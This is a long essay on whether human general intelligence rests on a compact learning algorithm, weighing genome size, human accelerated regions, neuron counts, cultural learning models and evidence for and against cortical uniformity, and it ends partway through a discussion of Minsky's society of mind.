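In Neural Networks and Deep Learning, Nielsen estimated the size of the addition. He put the difference between the human and chimpanzee genomes at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. Assigning half of that to the brain gives 125 million bits, or about 16 megabytes. This is equivalent to about 25 million English words, roughly thirty times the length of the King James Bible. He thought that no single person could understand that much, but a group of specialists perhaps could. He guessed that those 16 megabytes contain the most interesting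 principles of human thought, though most of the bits might only be fine-tuning.

The number of genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees depends on what one counts. Sandwalk's *Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (2025) gives a figure of about 1.4% of the letters where the two genomes line up, or about 44 million single-letter differences. The first chimpanzee genome paper reported 1.23%, and *MUMmer4*, which compared more of the DNA, reports 1.93%. These percentages leave out most of the DNA that one species has and the other lacks.

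Yoo and colleagues could include much more of that DNA because they had sequenced ape chromosomes almost end to end. Depending on the species, between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome did not line up one-to-one with another. Using even the lower figure in Nielsen's calculation would triple his result, to about 78 million words. But much of this DNA is repetitive material near the middles and ends of chromosomes, and some of the mismatch comes from the limits of alignment software. Also, as Sandwalk points out, an insertion of 1,000 letters is only one mutation. The larger measured difference therefore doesn't show that humans have three times as much new design.

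### Why most of the differences do nothing

A mutation that has no effect on survival still has a small chance of spreading to the whole species. A population of N people has 2N copies of the genome, and a new neutral mutation in one copy has a chance of 1/(2N) of eventually replacing every alternative. If each copy picks up u new mutations per generation, the whole population gets 2Nu of them, and the number that will eventually take over is

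2Nu × 1/(2N) = u.

The size of the population cancels out. Sandwalk sets u at 100, so 220,000 generations produce 22 million changes on each line, exactly half of the 44 million differences. That value is too high, because 100 is roughly the number of new mutations per person, not per copy of the genome. With u at 50, the calculation gives only 11 million changes on each line. Variation that existed before the split can supply the rest. Yoo and colleagues estimate that the ancestral population had an effective size of about 198,000, large enough for its members to differ at a great many positions. Chance therefore accounts for roughly the observed number of differences, and selection need not explain more than a small share.

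The functional share of the genome gives a rough ceiling on the share of human-line changes that affect function. If the 22 million changes fell evenly across the genome, about 2.4 million would be in the 10.7% that is constrained among mammals. Recording each change takes about ten bits, mostly for its position, so the whole list would take up about 3 megabytes. The true figure for these positions should be lower, because selection removes most changes there. But the list leaves out large duplications and any DNA that gained a function only in humans.

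### The changes that seem to matter

In Scientific American's *What Makes Us Human?*, the biostatistician Katherine Pollard describes a program she wrote to find DNA that selection may have changed in humans. It looked for stretches that had stayed nearly the same in other animals but changed quickly in humans, which biologists call human accelerated regions, or HARs. The first on her list, HAR1, is 118 letters long. Chickens and chimpanzees differ at only two of those letters after some 300 million years of separate evolution, whereas humans and chimpanzees differ at 18. HAR1 is active in neurons that help to lay out the developing cortex, but nobody knew exactly what it did there.

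Biologists have since identified about 3,000 HARs with an average length of 260 letters, according to *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development*. Together they would take up about 195 kilobytes. About 96% of them lie outside genes, and most of these turn the activity of a gene up or down, according to Gladstone's *Uniquely Human DNA Sequences Control Brain Development*. In *Resolving the three-dimensional interactome of human accelerated regions during human and chimpanzee neurodevelopment*, Pal, Noble and colleagues (2025) identified 2,963 genes that HARs target in both species. Many HARs thus seem to adjust the use of genes that humans share with chimpanzees.

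In 2025 a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) published a study of HARs in *Nature*. Gadye's article for the university, *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains*, reports that human neurons in a dish grew several neurites, the fibres that carry signals, while chimpanzee neurons grew only one or two. Chimpanzee neurons with human HARs grew more neurites. Even if every letter in the HARs had changed, they would account for less than 2% of the 44 million differences between the two genomes, so the article is wrong to say that they make up a big portion of the 1% difference.

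The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Rapidly Evolving DNA May Explain Human Brain Complexity*, reports more narrowly that the researchers tested 20 HARs and linked one variant in one of them to more neurite growth. The age of the cells also matters. In *Comparison of induced neurons reveals slower structural and functional maturation in humans*, Schörnig, Ju and colleagues (2021) found that chimpanzee and bonobo neurons had greater total neurite length than human ones during the first two weeks. Human neurons mature more slowly, but they ended up with more complex branches in transplant experiments described in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*.

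Other changes affect how many neurons the brain makes. *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain* (Song, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews a region called HARE5, whose human version makes the stem cells of the cortex produce more neurons. It also lists about ten working genes that arose by duplication on the human line. Two of these, ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL, increase the production of neurons, and another, SRGAP2C, makes their branches mature more slowly. But when researchers deleted 409 HARs one at a time, only 15 deletions affected the growth of neural stem cells. Biologists have firmly linked only a handful of human-specific changes outside genes to any trait, so the list of changes that matter is far from complete.

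### A scaled-up primate brain

In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger. She counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a suspension and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as large, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only ten or eleven times as large. Humans fit the primate pattern, with 86 billion neurons, and Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) gives an estimate of 28 billion for chimpanzees. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, questioned the human figure, and Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended it. Even if that figure is 20 billion too high, humans have more than twice as many neurons as chimpanzees.

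Tripling the number of neurons takes very little new design. If every cell that gives rise to neurons divided once or twice more before stopping, the brain would have two to four times as many neurons. A few bits are enough to change the number of divisions, though evolution may have needed many mutations to get the same effect.

Size may not be the only important difference between human and ape brains. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* reports that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. Herculano-Houzel's team found no such difference in the prefrontal cortex's share of volume or neurons, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region, the Hallmark of the Human Brain*. The anthropologist Ralph Holloway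 holds that reorganisation mattered at least as much as size, according to *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution*. Song and colleagues note that most types of brain cell are the same in mice and humans and occur in similar proportions. This is evidence against new kinds of cells, but counting cells cannot reveal new wiring between them.

Herculano-Houzel argues that other apes lack the extra neurons humans have, even if neurons are useful and easy to specify, because they need too much energy. A billion neurons use about six kilocalories a day, so the extra 58 billion in a human brain use about 350, which an ape on a raw diet would struggle to find. She suggests that cooking provided enough energy for the larger brain. If so, the speed of human evolution shows how quickly brains could grow once food allowed it, but is little evidence of how long it takes to find a learning algorithm.

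### A small change to a long design

Even if the change was tiny, the result need not have a short description. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity,

K(human) ≤ K(ape) + K(human | ape) + c,

where K(human | ape) is the length of the shortest program that turns the ape design into the human one, and c is a small constant. The short time since the split suggests that K(human | ape) is small. It puts no limit on K(ape), because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to build the ape's brain. Similarly, a programmer who raises a spreadsheet's limit from 100 rows to a million may change a single number and make it useful for entirely new purposes, but the spreadsheet program is as long as before.

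Nielsen acknowledged that chimpanzees are remarkable thinkers and that the key to intelligence might lie mostly in what they share with humans, although he preferred to think it did not.

The argument gives some evidence that the brain design humans inherited from their ape ancestors was flexible. No ape ancestor did algebra, so selection cannot have built parts of the brain for algebra. If making an ape's brain larger and adjusting it slightly was enough to produce human intelligence, much of what was already there must have been useful for far more than an ape's daily life. But a flexible design can have many parts, and this evidence does not show how many.

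### The case for culture

Brain size and technology did not grow together. Herculano-Houzel estimates that *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals had 76 to 90 billion neurons, about as many as people today. Song and colleagues report no increase in brain size between archaic and modern humans, whose lines split roughly 600,000 years ago. Farming began only about 10,000 years ago, and modern science only a few centuries ago. Most of the difference between a physicist and a hunter-gatherer of 20,000 years ago is almost certainly learned.

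Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people are not especially good at solving problems alone. He thinks they succeed mainly through culture, because each generation inherits and improves on a stock of skills that no individual could invent. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived partly on nardoo, a fern that is poisonous unless properly prepared. The explorers skipped some of the steps, and grew weaker however much they ate. Burke and Wills died, while a companion, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

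Henrich also cites a 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but far better at learning a solution by watching someone else.

In a 2004 paper, Henrich modelled how a population gains or loses a skill. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most do worse, but a few do better by luck or insight. If α is the typical loss in copying, β measures how much the results vary, and N is the number of learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

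−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill therefore grows only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). When α is eight times β, the threshold is about 1,700 people. A group smaller than that slowly loses skill, even if its members have the same brains as people in a larger group that keeps improving. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost some tools after the sea cut them off from Australia, though other anthropologists dispute both the losses and the explanation.

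### Culture needs a capable learner

The obvious reply is that chimpanzees raised in human culture do not become scientists. In the 1940s and 1950s, Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, and she learned to say about four words. Chimpanzees' throats are poorly suited to speech, but even later chimpanzees who were taught to sign learned a hundred or more signs but very little grammar. By contrast, deaf children in Nicaragua who were brought together in new schools from the late 1970s developed a sign language with its own grammar, which no adult had taught them. Culture also needs people who can invent things and recognise better methods.

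Henrich accepts that the human brain changed. He thinks culture and genes evolved together, because once there were useful skills to copy, children who were better at copying had an advantage. The disagreement is about whether the learner needed a new way of reasoning or only better versions of abilities that apes already had. Chimpanzees can learn some skills from each other. In 2024, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that chimpanzees learned from trained companions how to open a puzzle box that none of them had managed to open in three months.

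In Henrich's model, a modest improvement in learning could have a very large effect. If α is fifteen times β, skills accumulate only in a population of more than 1.8 million learners, several times the number of chimpanzees alive today. Reducing the ratio to eight, through more accurate copying or more frequent improvements, lowers the threshold to 1,700. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a species could go from almost no cumulative culture to a great deal of it without any new algorithm. The short time since the split fits this explanation as well as it fits the late discovery of a simple core, so it doesn't favor either one.

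## Whether the cerebral cortex runs one learning algorithm

The cortical uniformity hypothesis holds that every area of the neocortex, the part of the brain that people rely on most for thinking, runs essentially the same learning algorithm. Some neuroscientists infer this from the tissue, which looks much the same throughout the neocortex. Their evidence bears on whether the brain's design is one general mechanism or thousands of special ones, which can't be settled by the size of the genome or the short time since humans split from chimpanzees.

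The neocortex, which only mammals have, is the folded outer sheet of the brain. In humans it is two to four millimetres thick, has an area of about a fifth of a square metre and contains about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Anatomists divide it into six layers. Signals from the eyes, ears and skin arrive mainly in layer 4 by way of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Neurons in layers 2 and 3 send signals to other areas of cortex, those in layer 5 to lower parts of the brain and the spinal cord, and those in layer 6 back to the thalamus.

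In the 1950s, the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that responds to touch. Neurons above and below one another mostly responded to the same patch of skin and the same kind of touch, while neurons a fraction of a millimetre to the side could respond to something else. He called each vertical group a column.

### From similar tissue to one algorithm

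In a 1978 essay, Mountcastle proposed that all parts of the neocortex perform the same basic operation. Hawkins popularized the idea in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, which the online essay *How uniform is the neocortex?* quotes at length. As Hawkins tells it, the areas for hearing, touch, movement and language have the same layers, cell types and connections, and the differences are often so slight that trained anatomists disagree about them. An area is visual because it gets signals from the eyes. Mountcastle allowed that genes specify how areas connect, and he thought these connections also explained the slight differences in how areas look.

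Hawkins added a theory of what the common operation is. In *On Intelligence*, he argued that the cortex learns how small patterns make up larger ones, as notes make up melodies, and uses this to predict what comes next. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he proposed that each of about 150,000 columns learns its own models of whole objects. A column with input from one fingertip would learn a cup by tracking where on the cup each sensation occurs. When several fingers touch the cup, their columns would compare possible objects and identify it faster than is possible with one finger. Kurzweil's claim that the cortex repeats the same modules is another version of Mountcastle's idea.

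As an argument that general intelligence has a short description, the reasoning runs:

1. The tissue of the neocortex is much the same everywhere.
2. Similar tissue runs the same algorithm, so areas differ only in their connections and in what they have learned.
3. The neocortex does most of the work in human intelligence.
4. So one algorithm, together with a plan of the connections, accounts for most of general intelligence.
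5. A single algorithm that works for everything is compact.

Cortical areas are similar, at least in outline. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (Granier, Wilmes and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same kinds of components and patterns of connection recur across cortical areas and across mammals. Cell types also predict much of the wiring. In *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex* (2014), a talk arguing against uniformity, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cites a study of the touch area in rodents in which the types of cells present accounted for about 75% of the variation in how they connected.

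But a similar appearance is weak evidence that two pieces of cortex do the same thing, because a coarse resemblance can hide important differences. It is more informative to give a piece of cortex an unusual input and see what it does.

### Ferrets with visual input to auditory cortex

The best-known experiments of this kind come from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* traces the method to work on newborn hamsters, in which nerve fibres from the eye grew into new places after a surgeon destroyed one of their usual targets. Ferrets suit the method because they are born so immature that the fibres from the thalamus have not yet grown into the main part of the cortex.

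For *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000), Sharma, Angelucci and Sur operated on six ferrets one day after birth. They destroyed the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that receives many fibres from the eye, and cut the input to the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound. Fibres from the eye then grew into this sound relay. The researchers left the relay's connections to the cortex intact, so the auditory cortex received visual signals by its usual route.

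Once the ferrets were adults, the researchers showed them stripes at different angles and recorded which patches of cortex became active. In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds most strongly to edges at a particular angle, and its neighbours respond most strongly to similar angles. At some points, called pinwheels, all the angles meet like the spokes of a wheel. The rewired auditory cortex had a similar map, and its neurons were as selective as those in visual cortex. But the map was less orderly, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in visual cortex. The auditory cortex of two normal ferrets did not respond to the stripes.

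The wiring had changed as well. A tracer injected at one spot marked about four clusters of connected cells in normal auditory cortex, and about twelve in both rewired auditory cortex and normal visual cortex. The clusters in rewired cortex were larger and less regularly spaced than those in visual cortex. The input may explain some of this irregularity, because most of the rerouted fibres came from a different class of retinal cell than those that supply visual cortex.

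In a companion study, Sur's group rewired one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to respond in one way to a light and in another to a sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for light. Destroying the ordinary visual part of the thalamus on that side made little difference. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex nearly abolished the response to light but left the response to sound intact. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from finer ones, though their vision was less sharp than normal. In MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*, Sur cautioned that input from the environment does not "write on a blank slate".

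The group did not test whether the ferrets could recognise objects using the rewired cortex, or even whether they could use its map of angles to tell a vertical edge from a horizontal one. Primary visual and primary auditory cortex also have similar functions, since both do the first cortical processing of signals from a sense organ. Nobody sent visual input to an area with a very different function, such as the prefrontal cortex. The experiment is good evidence that primary sensory areas have a lot in common, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the neocortex.

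The result could also mean that cortex has one built-in response to visual input and another to sound. It would then look flexible in rewiring experiments but would be a collection of special mechanisms. *How uniform is the neocortex?* compares this to stem cells, which start out alike and become muscle or nerve depending on the signals around them, with a separate programme in the genome for each. Its author used to favour this explanation but gave it up because of deep learning, in which one general method had learned to recognise images, produce speech and play Go. Evolution cannot have prepared a built-in response to Go boards. Deep learning shows that general learning methods exist, which makes it more plausible that the cortex uses one.

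### Blind people, deaf cats and existing capacities

Blindness from birth is a natural version of the ferret experiment. Brain scans of people born blind have shown activity in the visual cortex when they read Braille or listen to complex sounds. In one study, magnetic pulses aimed at the visual cortex doubled the errors blind people made when reading Braille. A common interpretation is that touch and hearing had taken over the unused cortex, which would be hard to explain if each area could do only one job.

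Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, reject this interpretation. They count a change as reorganisation only if an area gets a new input and performs a new computation that affects behaviour. They argue that the famous cases fail this test because each area was strengthening something it could already do. In one of their examples, a small stroke destroyed the patch of a mouse's cortex that responds mainly to one whisker. Nearby neurons that had already responded weakly to that whisker responded more strongly once researchers plucked the mouse's other whiskers, forcing it to rely on that one, but no other nearby neurons began to respond to it.

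They find the Braille result suspicious because pulses over the visual cortex disrupted reading more than pulses over the area for touch in the reading hand, and because the effects of such pulses spread to other parts of the brain. Most of the activity that touch and sound cause in blind people's visual cortex is in higher visual areas, which respond to touch and sound in sighted people too. One of these areas normally responds to the sight of bodies. In blind people, it still responds to bodies, but through touch, as when they feel a model of a hand.

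Sound can also reach the primary visual cortex. *Pathways of Cross-Modal Access to the Visual Cortex in Late Blindness* found that in people who became blind later in life, sounds activated the thalamus after 20 milliseconds, the auditory cortex after 38 and the primary visual cortex after about 50. The short delay suggests a direct connection from auditory to visual cortex. The paper cites earlier modelling of brain scans that found such a connection in both sighted and blind people, but a stronger one in the blind. This fits Makin and Krakauer's view that blindness amplifies connections that everyone has.

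The same seems to be true of people who lose part of the brain. *How uniform is the neocortex?* mentions a man who lost the left half of his brain at age five and still graduated from college. Language usually depends mostly on the left side, so his right side seems to have taken over language. Makin and Krakauer reply that the right side helps with language in most healthy people too, and that many children who have a stroke around birth never fully recover.

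Deaf cats provide more direct evidence, because researchers can switch off a small piece of a cat's cortex by cooling it. Cats that are deaf from birth are better than hearing cats at locating things at the edge of their vision. This advantage disappeared when researchers cooled the area that hearing cats use to locate sounds, so in deaf cats that area had evidently come to help with locating things by sight. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on the cats' vision.

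These findings are strong evidence against the idea that any piece of cortex can learn any job, but much weaker evidence against a common algorithm. Suppose the area for bodies has inborn connections to areas that control the limbs and process touch. A general learning algorithm there would probably learn about bodies whichever sense supplied the information. An inborn algorithm specifically for bodies would give the same result. Mountcastle expected genes to fix the connections between areas, so he could accept nearly all of Makin and Krakauer's evidence.

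Makin and Krakauer think the ferrets' auditory cortex could handle visual signals because auditory and visual cortex share a basic architecture and perform a similar operation on whatever input they get. For primary sensory areas, this is close to what Mountcastle proposed, but they doubt that it extends to prefrontal cortex, where the architecture is different.

### Ten computations or one

Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *The atoms of neural computation*, proposed that the cortex consists of many different building blocks, something like the basic instructions in a microprocessor. They wrote that after nearly four decades, neuroscientists still did not agree on whether a single repeated circuit exists. In a longer companion document, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, they gave what they called a preliminary list of ten computations that the cortex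 seems to perform, with a likely location for each.

Byrnes replied in 2020 that one algorithm could cover all ten. He imagined that the cortex builds a huge number of small models, each of which predicts that certain inputs or other models will be active. These models combine when their predictions agree, so a model of purple and a model of a jar form a model of a purple jar.

| Computation | Likely place | Byrnes's explanation |
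|---|---|---|
| Rapid classification of things perceived | Visual system | Every area matches its input to its models |
| Recognising complex patterns in space and time | Sensory areas | Models exchange estimates of what is present |
| Efficient coding of inputs | Sensory and other systems | Every area recodes the signals it receives |
| Working memory | Prefrontal cortex | Active models fade gradually |
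| Decision making | Prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia | The basal ganglia favour patterns that have led to reward |
| Routing information | Many areas | Each model sends its predictions to particular places |
| Gain control, which keeps responses within a useful range | Many areas | Part of the common algorithm |
| Putting events in sequence | Language and motor areas, prefrontal cortex | Any model can include time |
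| Representing and transforming variables | Motor and higher areas | Groups of neurons encode values everywhere |
| Variable binding | Prefrontal cortex, basal ganglia and higher areas | Models of words combine with models of grammatical roles |

Two of the ten, routing and gain control, are not evidence of differences between areas, because Marcus and colleagues themselves place them in many parts of the cortex. Two others depend partly on the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex that help select actions. Variable binding, which means attaching an arbitrary item to a role, is probably the hardest for a pattern recogniser. It lets the same machinery represent both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". One proposal represents each word and each role as a long list of numbers, and combines each word with its role using a kind of multiplication written ⊗. The first sentence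 contains subject ⊗ dog + object ⊗ man, and the second contains subject ⊗ man + object ⊗ dog. The same connections would work for a cat. Neuroscientists do not know whether the brain has the precise wiring that this requires.

Byrnes qualified his claim by saying that areas have different settings, such as the density of certain neurons, and that the genome specifies a rough wiring diagram that learning then refines. He expected that visual cortex could control muscles if it were connected to them, though less well than motor cortex does. He has since added a warning to these early posts that he wrote them while still teaching himself neuroscience and that they contain mistakes and confusions. His explanations in the table are therefore best read as a sketch of how one algorithm might cover the list. In later work, he has put more weight on the claim that the cortex and several other parts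 of the brain learn their content from scratch, which could be true even if they use several learning algorithms.

Marcus also based an argument on the neural networks of the time. Suppose a network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones. Even numbers end in 0, so the input for the last digit is always off. In standard training, a connection changes in proportion to the activity of its input, so the connections from the last digit never change. When given an odd number, the network gets the last digit wrong. But infants a few months old can extend simple patterns of sounds to sounds they have never heard in that role. Marcus concluded that layers of pattern detectors are not enough for language.

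Marcus and colleagues also wrote in *The atoms of neural computation* that uniform artificial networks had made little progress in reasoning and understanding language. Large language models have since become very good at both. Most of them consist of one kind of block repeated dozens of times, and they apply the same learned connections at every position in a text, so a rule learned in one place carries over to the others. Their success disproves the general claim that a uniform architecture can't handle language, but it doesn't show that the cortex handles language in the same way, because nobody has found a mechanism that would copy learned connections from one cortical column to another.

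### Differences between areas

The objections from anatomy have held up better. Motor cortex has hardly any visible layer 4. Marcus and colleagues report that some neurons in prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines, the tiny bumps that receive signals, as similar neurons in primary visual cortex. About 75% of the inhibitory neurons in visual cortex contain the protein parvalbumin, whereas the largest class in prefrontal cortex, at about 45%, contains calretinin. Motor cortex has strong local connections from layer 2 down to layer 5, whereas many of the prominent local connections in sensory areas run upwards. Marcus and colleagues also found no published experiment like Sur's that had successfully sent visual input to a very different area, such as prefrontal cortex.

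They add that important differences could be invisible under a microscope. Two neurons in layer 5 may have the same shape but carry different molecular tags. One tag could make a neuron connect to cells with a matching molecule, while the other makes the growth of connections depend on activity. The two neurons would then follow different wiring rules even though the tissue looks uniform.

Biologists can now look for such differences by reading which genes are active in individual cells. In 2018, Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues compared nearly 24,000 cells from a visual area and a motor area at opposite ends of the mouse cortex, and sorted them into 133 types. Nearly all types of inhibitory neuron occurred in both areas. Most types of excitatory neuron, which include those that send signals over long distances, occurred in only one area. In 2023, Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues found the same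 24 broad classes of cell in all eight areas of human cortex they studied, but in quite different proportions. Primary visual cortex differed most from the others, with an enlarged layer 4 and some specialised inhibitory neurons.

These results are consistent with both views. One would expect the 24 shared classes if areas run one algorithm with different settings, and neurons that send signals to different places may need different genes just to find their targets. But a difference in gene activity could also change how a neuron learns. The atlases list the cell types in each area but don't show what those cells compute.

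The MICrONS map of 2025 provides some of the best evidence so far that one wiring rule applies in several areas of the cortex. Researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then traced the wiring of the same cubic millimetre of tissue, which contains more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million connections. One analysis of the map found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect to each other, whether they were in the same layer, different layers or different visual areas. The map covers only visual areas, so it can't show whether the rule also holds in prefrontal or motor cortex.

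### No agreed algorithm

If the whole neocortex runs one algorithm, neuroscientists should be able to identify it, but they don't yet agree on what it is. A leading candidate is predictive coding. In its standard form, each level of the cortex sends predictions to the level below, which sends back only the errors. This requires some neurons to represent predictions and others to represent errors.

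O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, argues instead that the cortex probably does something similar to backpropagation, the method that trains nearly all modern artificial networks by working out how much each connection contributed to an error. His reason is that nothing else has come close to it in practice. In his theory, the cortex alternates between a prediction and an outcome about five times a second. Many weak signals from layer 6 first produce a prediction in part of the thalamus. Then a few very strong signals from layer 5 arrive in a burst and replace the prediction with what happened. The thalamus passes both on to the cortex, and the change from one to the other serves as the error, so no neuron has to represent the error separately.

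A connection then needs to respond only to a change in activity. Let x₁ and y₁ be the firing rates of the sending and receiving neurons during the prediction, and x₂ and y₂ their rates during the outcome. A simple rule of this kind changes the strength of the connection in proportion to

x₂y₂ − x₁y₁.

If both neurons go from 25 to 50 spikes per second, the result is 2,500 − 625 = 1,875, and the connection strengthens. If they go from 50 to 25, the result is −1,875, and the connection weakens. If the rates stay constant, the connection does not change.

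O'Reilly reports that he and his colleagues found this pattern in a laboratory preparation of living neurons. They stimulated pairs of neurons at one rate for a tenth of a second, then at the same or a different rate for another tenth. After ten repetitions, connections had strengthened where the rate rose, weakened where it fell and stayed the same where it was steady. Stimulation at a steady rate of 50 had no effect, although it produced the most activity. This result is hard to reconcile with the older and simpler Hebbian theory, in which neurons that are highly active together strengthen their connection.

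The experiment supports the rule for single connections, but it does not show that the brain combines such changes across many areas into something as effective as backpropagation. O'Reilly calls his claim that only one theory fits the evidence "deliberately provocative", and agrees that rival versions of error-driven learning still need testing. He also accepts evidence that some output neurons in layer 5 use a separate mechanism to learn much faster, from events several seconds apart, so his account has more than one learning rule.

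### How short a uniform cortex would be

If one algorithm runs throughout the cortex, we can estimate how much information it would take to specify the differences between areas. A widely used map from 2016 divides each half of the human cortex into 180 areas. There are 180 × 179 = 32,220 possible one-way connections between them, so recording which ones exist takes about 4 kilobytes, at one bit each. Giving every area a hundred one-byte settings adds 18 kilobytes. Even with a thousand areas, the list of connections would take only about 125 kilobytes. Byrnes's settings and wiring diagram could therefore fit easily in a small program.

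The algorithm itself could be much longer, even if a description needs only one copy of a repeated circuit. Marcus concedes that his evidence doesn't exclude a single repeated circuit, as long as it is a very complicated one. Suppose the circuit's design consists of ten one-byte numbers for each ordered pair of cell types, covering how likely they are to connect and how the connection changes with learning. For the 24 classes that all areas share, this takes about 6 kilobytes. For 700 types, the lower end of a range that Marcus mentions, it takes 4.9 megabytes. The estimate depends almost entirely on how many of the differences between neurons affect what the circuit computes, which nobody knows.

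A learning algorithm also needs something to learn from and a goal, and other parts of the brain provide much of this. The hippocampus stores new memories of events, and people who lose it on both sides of the brain can form hardly any. The basal ganglia use dopamine signals to learn which actions lead to reward. The hypothalamus and brainstem produce hunger, pain and other drives that make some outcomes better than others. These older parts are much less uniform than the cortex. A 2023 atlas of the whole human brain, which sorted cells into more than 3,000 groups, showed especially diverse cells in the midbrain and hindbrain. An artificial mind could do without hunger, but it would still need goals and some kind of training signal.

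The cerebellum shows that uniform brain tissue can be fairly specialised and does not necessarily produce general intelligence. It contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, in a circuit even more regular than the cortex's. Yet people with severe damage to it can usually still hold a conversation and solve problems, though they have great trouble with balance and coordination.

Mice, like humans, have a six-layered neocortex. If cortical uniformity extends across mammals, a description of the human cortex's algorithm would also describe the mouse's. To specify a human scientist, the description would also have to include whatever separates the two species, including a cortex with about a thousand times as many neurons, different connections between areas and a culture to learn from.

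## General ability as evidence for a simple core, and the case for many mechanisms

People learn to do many things that none of their distant ancestors did, such as designing rockets. Byrnes regards this as better evidence for a simple core than the size of the genome, though not as good as cortical uniformity. Because the evidence is about what people can learn, it doesn't depend on whether every area of the cortex works in the same way. His argument runs:

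1. People can learn rocket engineering, and nothing like it existed in the environment where humans evolved.
2. Natural selection could not prepare the brain for a subject that did not exist, so the brain must learn it by relying on assumptions that hold almost everywhere.
3. There are few such assumptions. Byrnes's examples are that patterns tend to recur, that they are often localised in time and space, and that things are often made of other things.
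4. A learning algorithm that relies only on a few broad assumptions can't be very complicated.

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, which he last revised in January 2026, he makes the same argument with quantum mechanics as the example. He can see how an algorithm based on simple, general principles could eventually invent quantum mechanics, but not how a horribly complicated contraption could.

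### How much a broad assumption can do

Every learner has to assume something, and *The Roots of Rationality* cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that any assumption will mislead a learner in some environment. If every sequence of wet and dry days were equally likely, no forecasting method would beat a coin toss, because whatever the last ten days were like, half of the sequences that could follow would begin with a wet day. A forecaster who assumes that tomorrow will resemble today beats a coin toss in most real climates, but would always be wrong in a place where wet and dry days alternated.

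A short assumption can save a learning program a lot of work. In a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, about 50 million pairs of pixels could be related. A program that assumes related pixels are side by side can start with only 19,800 pairs. This assumption takes a line or two of code, and it is as useful for pictures of rockets as for pictures of antelopes. This supports Byrnes's claim that a few assumptions can be useful in subjects that nobody foresaw.

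### Old skills, long programs and teachers

Byrnes admits that one could call toolmaking or animal tracking similar to rocket engineering, but only because they share very general features, such as having parts, which are the features he has in mind. But rocket engineering could also draw on several mechanisms that are each useful for many tasks. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants start with separate systems for reasoning about objects, other agents, number and space. A rocket engineer could use all of these, along with language and a talent for planning. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* suggests that language, planned hand movements, music and dance share one facility, which would make it useful far beyond its original purpose. Twenty such mechanisms could be combined five at a time in 15,504 ways. Rocket engineering therefore shows that the brain's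 mechanisms are useful for new purposes, but not that there are only one or two of them.

A program can also be long even if it makes few assumptions. The H.264 video standard, finished in 2003, relies mainly on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are alike and that each frame resembles the one before. It works on footage of things that did not exist in 2003, yet its specification runs to hundreds of pages. Most of the detail makes files smaller. A cruder program could use the same two assumptions in a few hundred lines, but its files would be larger.

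The brain may have similar refinements. *Structuring Intelligence* argues that a modular brain handles varied tasks more efficiently than any single representation could. That would explain why evolution produced a complicated brain even if a simpler one could do the same things more slowly. Byrnes accepts that the brain's layout and settings might be fairly complicated, but he thinks some of that complexity only speeds up learning or serves abilities that an artificial mind wouldn't need, such as a sense of smell.

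Engineers also have teachers, textbooks and computers. Byrnes answers in *Foom & Doom 1* that humans invented all of these without outside help, using one brain design. So the design must be capable of invention, but perhaps only in very small steps. In Henrich's model of culture, a large enough population can build up great skill even if its learners mostly copy and only occasionally improve something.

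### Minsky's society of mind

Trying to build a robot led Minsky to the opposite view, that intelligence needs many mechanisms. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) describes the project, which Minsky and Seymour Papert ran at MIT in the late 1960s. The robot looked at a structure of children's blocks through cameras and tried to build a copy with a mechanical hand. It needed hundreds of small programs, with names such as Move, See and Grasp. It could rarely work out an object's shape from vision alone, so it also needed knowledge of which objects were likely to be there. Minsky and Papert found that no single method was good enough.

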